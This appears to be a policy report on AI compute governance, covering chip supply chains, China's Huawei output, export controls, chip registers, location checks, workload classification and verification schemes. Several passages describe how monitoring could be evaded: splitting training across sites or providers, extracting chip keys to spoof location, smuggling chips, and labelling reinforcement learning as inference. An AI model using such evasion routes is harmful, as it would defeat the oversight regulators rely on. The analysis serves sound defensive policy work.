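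High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies the processor with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), which names no author, puts the combined market share of SK Hynix and Samsung at about 88%. Even the leading companies have problems with heat and yield in their tallest stacks.

Packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, is the standard for leading AI chips. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC aims to process 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, about twice its capacity a year earlier, and that Nvidia has secured roughly half of the 2026 output.

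The scarcest component has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which it expects to stay scarce through 2027. These two components would also help a government count AI chips, because almost all of them go into AI hardware. The four big designers took over 90% of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, most of which became chips for phones, computers and other products.

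### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below breaks the estimated total down by type, counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Likely source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
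| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the same year is about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but low yields and scarce memory could hold it back, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* in Tom's Hardware.

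The split between Chinese and foreign memory is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says a card built on the 950PR carries HBM, but Epoch AI infers from photographs and specifications that the chip uses something slower. The same article, from late November, says no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, but removing them all would lower Huawei's output only from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

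H100-equivalents also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in use. The table credits a 910C with about 80% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

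The 950PR is designed for inference. The other chips in the table add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough in theory for 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days each. But leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones for inference, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. If they ran at 40% of their top speed in training, they would perform almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, well above the thresholds in American state laws.

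### Memory as the limit

SMIC makes the processors for most of Huawei's new chips. Industry insiders put its yield of working advanced chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. Its best process in mass production also fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips.

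SMIC nevertheless has enough wafer capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that they need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. SMIC could process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, by a conservative estimate, and should reach 80,000 in 2027.

Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million to China that December. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses in packaging. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

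CXMT, China's largest maker of this type of memory, is not ready to fill the gap. It has sent samples of a recent generation of HBM to Chinese chip designers, but its yield is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because of component shortages.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors. The first is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the second is how much more computing speed it gets from each gigabyte:

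2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028 Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents a year using Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or 1% of Nvidia's output. As China makes more memory, Huawei's slow chips become a larger problem than the memory supply. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

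These forecasts depend on company plans, which can change. In September 2026 Huawei moved the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A faster chip would help, but Huawei would still have to find high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it. Smuggling HBM could not realistically close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

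### Controls on chip-making equipment

The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, under American pressure, and extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023. The EUV ban limits the speed of Chinese chips, because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller with the machines it has. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay roughly level with TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020 until at least the end of the decade.

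The gradual tightening gave Chinese factories time to stock up. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). By one estimate they now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of most of the DUV machines that can still be sold to China and stop ASML from servicing those already there. Allied governments would have a few months to adopt matching rules before the United States tried to enforce its own rules on their companies. In December, Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government opposes it.

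The servicing ban would probably matter more than the sales ban. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory companies already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. However, a government can use this threat only once. Chinese companies might respond by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart to copy them, and ASML would lose revenue and contact with the factories.

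Controls are much looser on the tools that bond chips on top of one another. Huawei plans to use such tools to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. It calls the method LogicFolding and has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack layers made with a far more advanced process.

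### Whether export controls build a rival industry

Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks of compute governance. A country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, and the original suppliers can then no longer track, ration or deny its hardware. Export controls can speed this up by removing foreign competitors. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, and Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Developers who switch to Huawei also find faults in its software, and fixing these makes its chips better for later customers.

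The same process affects toolmakers. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the brokerage Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, which helps pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

Supporters of export controls reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had already set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

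Several Chinese projects began before the controls that might seem to have prompted them. Huawei released its rival to CUDA in 2018. SwaySure, a memory company with state investment, was founded in March 2022, seven months before the first broad American chip controls. The chipmaker XMC began building an HBM production line in February 2024, ten months before the United States restricted HBM. But the companies may have seen the controls coming, since the Netherlands had blocked EUV sales years earlier.

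Chinese behaviour towards goods that are still available is better evidence. Chinese factories bought DUV machines in large numbers while they could, and companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s when the US reopened sales in January 2026. Chinese buyers evidently still prefer foreign technology. But the Chinese government has different priorities, and Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80% of demand. Chinese companies have also begun to make their own bonding tools, even though they can import them. Lifting the controls would probably bring back some sales without making China as dependent on foreign technology as it was before.

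Much of the money for China's memory expansion comes from the AI boom. CXMT earned a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. It does not sell HBM in volume, but it sells ordinary memory, and prices for that have soared because of a worldwide shortage.

So far, China's rival chip industry has not gained market share overall. Its three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They are growing, but TSMC is growing faster because of AI. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they are weak evidence about AI chips alone. China has been denied EUV lithography machines for seven years and does not yet have one of its own in commercial use. Export controls have probably sped up China's move to domestic suppliers without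 being its main cause, and have slowed that move most where the technology is hardest to copy.

The effect on compute governance depends on who is governing. The United States cannot ration chips that SMIC and CXMT make for Huawei, but the Chinese government could, because production within China is concentrated too. An international register or production quota would need China's consent, and inspectors would have to watch a second, fairly small group of factories. *The Closing Window* argues that tracking new chips at the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold. That would remain true with two supply chains if both governments cooperated.

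### More designers in allied countries

Google and Amazon increasingly use chips they designed themselves, which weakens Nvidia's dominance. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027. But TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and all four depend on the same three companies for memory. A growing number of chip designers therefore does little to weaken a government's ability to control exports or count chips at the factory.

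Rules that depend on the designer or the sale would be harder to apply. A licence or location check built into every chip would need the cooperation of several companies instead of one. Google and Amazon also install most of their chips in their own data centres, so a register based on sales would miss them. To include them, the register would have to start with TSMC's deliveries.

### General-purpose processors and chips without HBM

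Compute governance would face a greater problem if developers could train advanced models on ordinary processors, which are in offices and data centres everywhere. A method called SLIDE seemed to make this possible in 2019. Only a small part of a neural network responds strongly to any one input, so SLIDE found that part with a quick look-up technique, which suits ordinary processors, and skipped most of the other calculations. On a test with 670,000 product categories, SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core processor than standard software did on an Nvidia V100, an AI chip of the time. An improved version in 2021 was up to seven times faster.

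The method did not displace AI chips. The test suited it unusually well, because a network that chooses among 670,000 categories can skip nearly all of them. A company founded to develop the idea announced a model with 1.6 billion parameters, about 1/250 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model this way. Large developers adopted mixture-of-experts models, a different form of the same idea that runs well on AI chips.

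Consumer graphics cards are a more practical substitute, as Pluralis's training run showed on a small scale. They would be harder to find and count, since so many people own them. But Nvidia and AMD, the main designers of these cards, also rely on outside factories to make them, so production would stay concentrated.

Chips that do without HBM are a more immediate concern. According to Tom's Hardware, some inference chips use the kind of memory found in phones, though chips for large-scale training still need HBM. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei has already used this approach for half of its 2026 units. Such chips read data more slowly, which matters most when a model generates its answer one token at a time. They are better suited to processing a user's input, where the chip does more calculation for each byte it reads. Control over HBM therefore restricts training more than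 inference, and new methods that need less memory bandwidth would make that control even less effective.

A way of making advanced chips without giant factories would undermine controls on production altogether. *The Closing Window* says this is unlikely to happen soon, because new semiconductor processes have taken decades to mature.

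## Can regulators see where chips are and what they are used for?

Regulators can find most large data centres and could trace new chips from the factory, but they can't yet verify what a data centre is computing without its owner's help. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how soon governments could use them. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, and those that "require R&D" look possible but have no working prototype.

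| Mechanism | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | That a large site is running | Deployable |
| On-site inspection | What hardware a known site holds | Deployable |
| Customs data | Trade patterns that suggest smuggling | Deployable |
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Deployable |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable if the provider cooperates |
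| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Customer checks | Who is behind an order | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Operation counters in chips | How much computation a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Requires R&D |
| Attested workloads | What code the chips ran | Requires R&D |

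The ratings come from published descriptions of these mechanisms, not from new tests.

### Where the large data centres are

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Its electricity supplier meters how much power it uses. Where planning records are public, applications for building permits and grid connections also show how big a site will be before it opens.

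An analyst can estimate from a site's power how many chips it holds and how large a training run it could support. The table below assumes H100s that draw 1.25 kilowatts each, counting the power for their servers but not for cooling, and run at 40% of top speed for 100 days.

| Training run | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
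| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York thresholds) | 29,000 | 37 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 180 megawatts |

A regulator who watched only sites above 100 megawatts would find the data centre used for a training run like Grok 4's, but could miss a smaller run that still exceeded the American thresholds. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the power needed for a run of a given size is falling.

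According to *The Closing Window*, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The largest held less than 2% of the total at the end of 2025, so "few" still means dozens at least.

Power readings can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial models, which can draw as much electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Smaller training runs hardly stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Splitting a large run among sites that each draw about that much power makes detection harder still.

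*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Military sites are a particular problem for an international agreement because a government may know exactly which chips its armed forces have but be unable to convince a rival without letting inspectors in.

### Chip registers

A chip register would give each chip a unique identity and record its owners until the chip is destroyed, much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Registering new chips is manageable because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

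Chips that have already been smuggled may have left no formal records, such as invoices or bank transfers, for investigators to trace. Governments that expect a ban might also secretly stockpile chips before it starts.

A chip register would have to be almost complete to rule out a secret frontier training run. If it covered 99% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, the missing 1% would equal 157,000 H100s, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. One organisation would have to gather nearly all the missing chips for such a run. That is unlikely if thousands of unconnected owners hold them, but plausible if one government does. An incomplete register can still help to enforce export controls, because investigators can use it to find which seller last had a diverted chip.

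Customs data can fill some of the gaps. Ansari describes how a researcher named Ramli compared recorded trade in chips with expected trade to find countries that might be stopovers for smuggled goods.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Executive Order 14110 called on the companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The American rule of November 2026 similarly requires chip suppliers to ask data centres about their clients.

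Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. H100s running at 40% of their top speed take about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. If the first warning came at a tenth of that, a customer with 758 H100s, roughly the limit in the November rule, would trigger it after about 38 days.

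The warning would show that the customer had used enough computation to train such a model, but not whether it had trained one. The method also can't cover companies that own their chips. To catch a customer that splits a training run between providers, the providers would have to share their records, and some providers are in countries that don't cooperate.

Identity checks have become more important as companies use foreign subsidiaries and brokers. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia advised "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. A neocloud can follow that advice only if it knows who ultimately owns each client.

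### Checking a chip's location

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster, so

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

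If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that landmark. It is usually much closer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap. Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

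This is often precise enough for export controls. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is more than 1,800 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University research centre that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

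Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about the price of two B200 servers that Chinese vendors advertised in 2025.

A location check can fail if someone extracts the secret key from the chip. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted country. Ansari considers location checks harder to fool than satellite positioning and regards large-scale deception as a theoretical concern so far. Nobody has published a test of these checks against a capable government.

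Nvidia already sells location software called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Chips from the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove their identity cryptographically. The tool lacks this feature for the older H100s and H200s.

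Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is equivalent to less than 2% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at about 5.9 million chips. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

Someone who buys smuggled chips has no reason to install the software. Requiring it on every chip would still help, because investigators would have a reason to visit whenever a chip failed to report. But a chip that stays in Malaysia can pass every location check even if its only user is a customer in China, so location checks can't replace customer checks.

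### The chip security bills in Congress

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The vote came shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

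*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision of the bill that the House committee approved in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Location checks by signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could also waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea. Supporters have nonetheless described the bill as a mandate for location checks, and a committee press release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* gives that impression.

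Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare for one. The criticism is fair, but the wording doesn't prevent the department from ordering surprise visits. The act's effectiveness therefore depends on which mechanism the department chooses.

The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lawmakers softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

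The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that would reward informants, went to the House in May 2026. It would also require BIS to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and to investigate every credible report within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports.

### Telling training from inference

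Training and inference use the same chips and mostly the same arithmetic, but they usually produce different patterns of activity. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, and the chips exchange data after every batch. Inference runs on small groups of chips, with little data passing between groups, and the load rises and falls with user demand.

Software can look for these patterns in power use, network traffic and the activity of chips and memory. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. False alarms would still be a problem if large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 of the large runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

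The tests also involved operators who had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically measured how well the classifiers perform against operators who try to hide what they are doing, and accuracy falls when a developer divides training among several providers. Ordinary changes in technology also make training harder to distinguish from inference. A company that uses a model to write training data for its next model runs inference around the clock at a steady rate, and low-communication methods make training sites exchange data less often.

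Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate, because the model generates attempts at a problem, which is inference, and then trains on them. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, about 80% of the computation was inference.

In reinforcement learning, some machines generate attempts at tasks. An observer could recognise these machines as part of a training run only by noticing that their answers went to a training system instead of to users, and that they kept receiving new parameters. Power readings don't show either of these things. A developer could also truthfully describe most of its reinforcement learning as inference, so an agreement that limits training but not inference would need a cumulative count of training compute, like the one in the EU's AI Act.

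### Verified workloads

If developers declared what they ran and gave evidence for it, inspectors would not have to guess from outside. Baker and colleagues divide the verification into two tasks: checking that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, and checking that no undeclared work took place, either in known data centres or on hidden chips.

One method for the first task is proof of learning. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between one save and the next. An inspector picks some of these segments at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result matches the following one. If the developer had falsified a share f of the segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment among n random checks would be

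1 − (1 − f)^n

If a developer falsified 5% of the segments, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. In a run with 10,000 segments, the inspector would have to repeat only 0.6% of the training. But chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so inspectors must allow for small differences. Researchers also still need reliable tests for records designed to deceive. The developer has to let the inspector use its model and data, and Yonadav Shavit, who developed the idea for use in regulation, suggested repeating the segments on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

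For the second task, inspectors could compare the declared work with the total computation a data centre could have done. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their top speed and 2.6 × 10^25 at 30%. If inspectors couldn't tell which speed was right, they would be unable to account for about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what DeepSeek-R1's training took. Baker and colleagues therefore list better estimates of chip use, based on power readings and the type of work, among the problems researchers need to solve.

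Hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip or server to report on or limit its use, could give more exact figures. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. H100s also have a protected area that can run code privately and sign a statement about what it ran. According to Ansari, this feature doesn't yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the instructions and data passing in and out.

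Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even at the slowest common estimate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold between the end of 2026 and mid-2032. Counters that covered only large clusters might then miss many models with the capabilities that worry governments today.

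*The Closing Window* describes a cruder option for governments that don't trust any monitoring. They could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the hardware has no power. This would be easy to verify, but the owners would lose all the benefits of running existing models.

### Six layers of verification

Every method has weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues propose using six largely independent ones together. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered rules for work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

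| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up to the total | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
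| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps and sensors might be ready sooner than new chip designs because inspectors could add some versions to existing chips.

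Combining layers helps more when they are independent. Six independent layers, each with an even chance of detecting a violation, would together detect it 98% of the time. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and part of the intelligence work at once, so the real figure would be lower. This is a good reason to develop the technical layers, even though the others are ready first.

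### Objections and replies

Monitoring can expose private or commercially valuable information. Records of computing use may show when a company is preparing a new model, and detailed logs could reveal its methods. Supporters would limit monitoring to very large users and collect only totals such as chip-hours where those are enough. Inspectors could run their analysis on sealed machines that release only the final result. Ansari accepts that these measures help, but says that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. For example, a regulator who sees only chip-hours can't tell a dangerous training run from a weather forecast.

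Monitoring features might also create new security risks. A spy could steal the data they collect, and a criminal or foreign government might take over a feature that can disable chips. Nvidia responded to proposals for built-in trackers by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." It has also denied that its location software contains a "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The security objection is strongest against remote shut-off. A location check doesn't need the power to stop a chip, and the Chip Security Act would not require that power. Baker and colleagues suggest that mechanisms that can enforce rules should need approval from several parties for each action.

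No chip can resist every attack by an owner who has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. To deter companies and criminals, the protections only need to make cheating more expensive than complying. States have more resources, but even they would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A hidden weakness introduced during manufacture would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

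Countries that import chips may also see foreign monitoring as a violation of their sovereignty, especially if the United States could switch off their data centres. Several governments could share that power, but nobody has worked out in detail how. A location check that reports only to the chip's owner and agreed auditors would be easier for these countries to accept.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence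 is better evidence that basic location reporting is feasible, though it doesn't show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

Manufacturers also worry about losing sales if foreign buyers distrust monitored chips. Baker and colleagues point out that verification could also increase sales. If the United States could confirm how a customer used its chips, it might allow exports that it now bans because it can't tell civilian uses from military ones.

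## Can restricting compute make matters worse?

Restricting compute could make matters worse if the restriction ended suddenly, led developers to find ways to manage with less hardware, or gave too much power to whoever controls the chips. It could also distract governments from dangers that need little compute. Researchers have modelled a sudden ending in some detail, but the evidence on the other harms is mostly single cases and judgement.

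### Overhang

An "overhang" is the progress that developers could make quickly if a restriction disappeared. Suppose governments stop all training of new frontier models for two years. Meanwhile a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A developer that spends the same amount after the ban as before it gets

(1.4 × 3)^2 ≈ 18

times as much effective compute. Better algorithms contribute a factor of nine and cheaper chips a factor of two. With the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chips that Barnett cites, the total would be about 15. Without the ban, developers would have made the same gain over two years, releasing several models along the way for researchers to study. After the ban, it could arrive in a single training run.

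A cap on the size of training runs would hold back less. Developers could use the better algorithms in runs just below the cap, so most of the ninefold gain would arrive gradually. Lifting the cap would then release mainly the twofold gain from cheaper chips. But companies might keep buying chips to serve their customers. If their hardware grew fourfold a year, as training compute has, they would have 16 times as much after two years and could quickly switch much of it to training.

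AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a jump. The restriction has to end suddenly or fail to stop evasion, and developers have to be able to catch up with where they would otherwise have been. A stable cap that nobody can evade causes no jump, however many chips pile up. Developers may be able to catch up only partly, because they learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Under a cap, companies would also miss out on the revenue, investment and research tools that better models bring.

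A cap might slow progress in chips and algorithms too. Researchers need compute for experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If a ban halved both logarithmic growth rates in the example, the 18-fold gain would shrink to about fourfold. However, Barnett's simulations of caps suggest that many useful ideas would still have fit within the compute allowed.

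In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. That case was the land speed record, which didn't rise during the Second World War, while aircraft engines improved. It rose rapidly from 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it, but didn't quite return to the old trend. Heninger suggests such cases are uncommon because governments rarely lift bans completely, and because investors and skilled workers leave a banned field. Demand for the field's inputs also falls, so they improve more slowly.

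A reader of the post on LessWrong proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The United States built few warships under the treaties and then a huge carrier fleet during World War II. Heninger found the tonnage data too unreliable to use, and the war itself could explain the surge.

The lack of precedents is some evidence against a large overhang, but few technologies depend on an input that grows as fast as AI compute. Heninger's point about falling demand also applies better to a ban on all AI than to a cap on training. Under a cap, companies would still want chips for inference, which already accounts for much of chip use.

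### Building more chips during a pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Both countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. The plan's supporters want the extra compute so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in numbers that nobody can interpret.

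Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the extra chips would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion would be 25 times faster (5^2), so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, it would take less than a day. These figures extrapolate an estimate about a process that nobody has observed. Forethought also points out that the harm could be greatest if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

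Plan A proposes making the data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. By the time a government caught the other cheating, its rival would already have pulled ahead, and carrying out the threat would mean losing its own data centres and probably much of its industry. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chips and factories while software improves slowly. Governments could add chips later, but they would find it much harder to destroy valuable chips they already had. The main drawback is that extra compute is probably a safer way to make models more capable than better software, because developers with plenty of compute can keep using models whose reasoning people can read. Better software can also leak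 to secret projects more easily than chips can.

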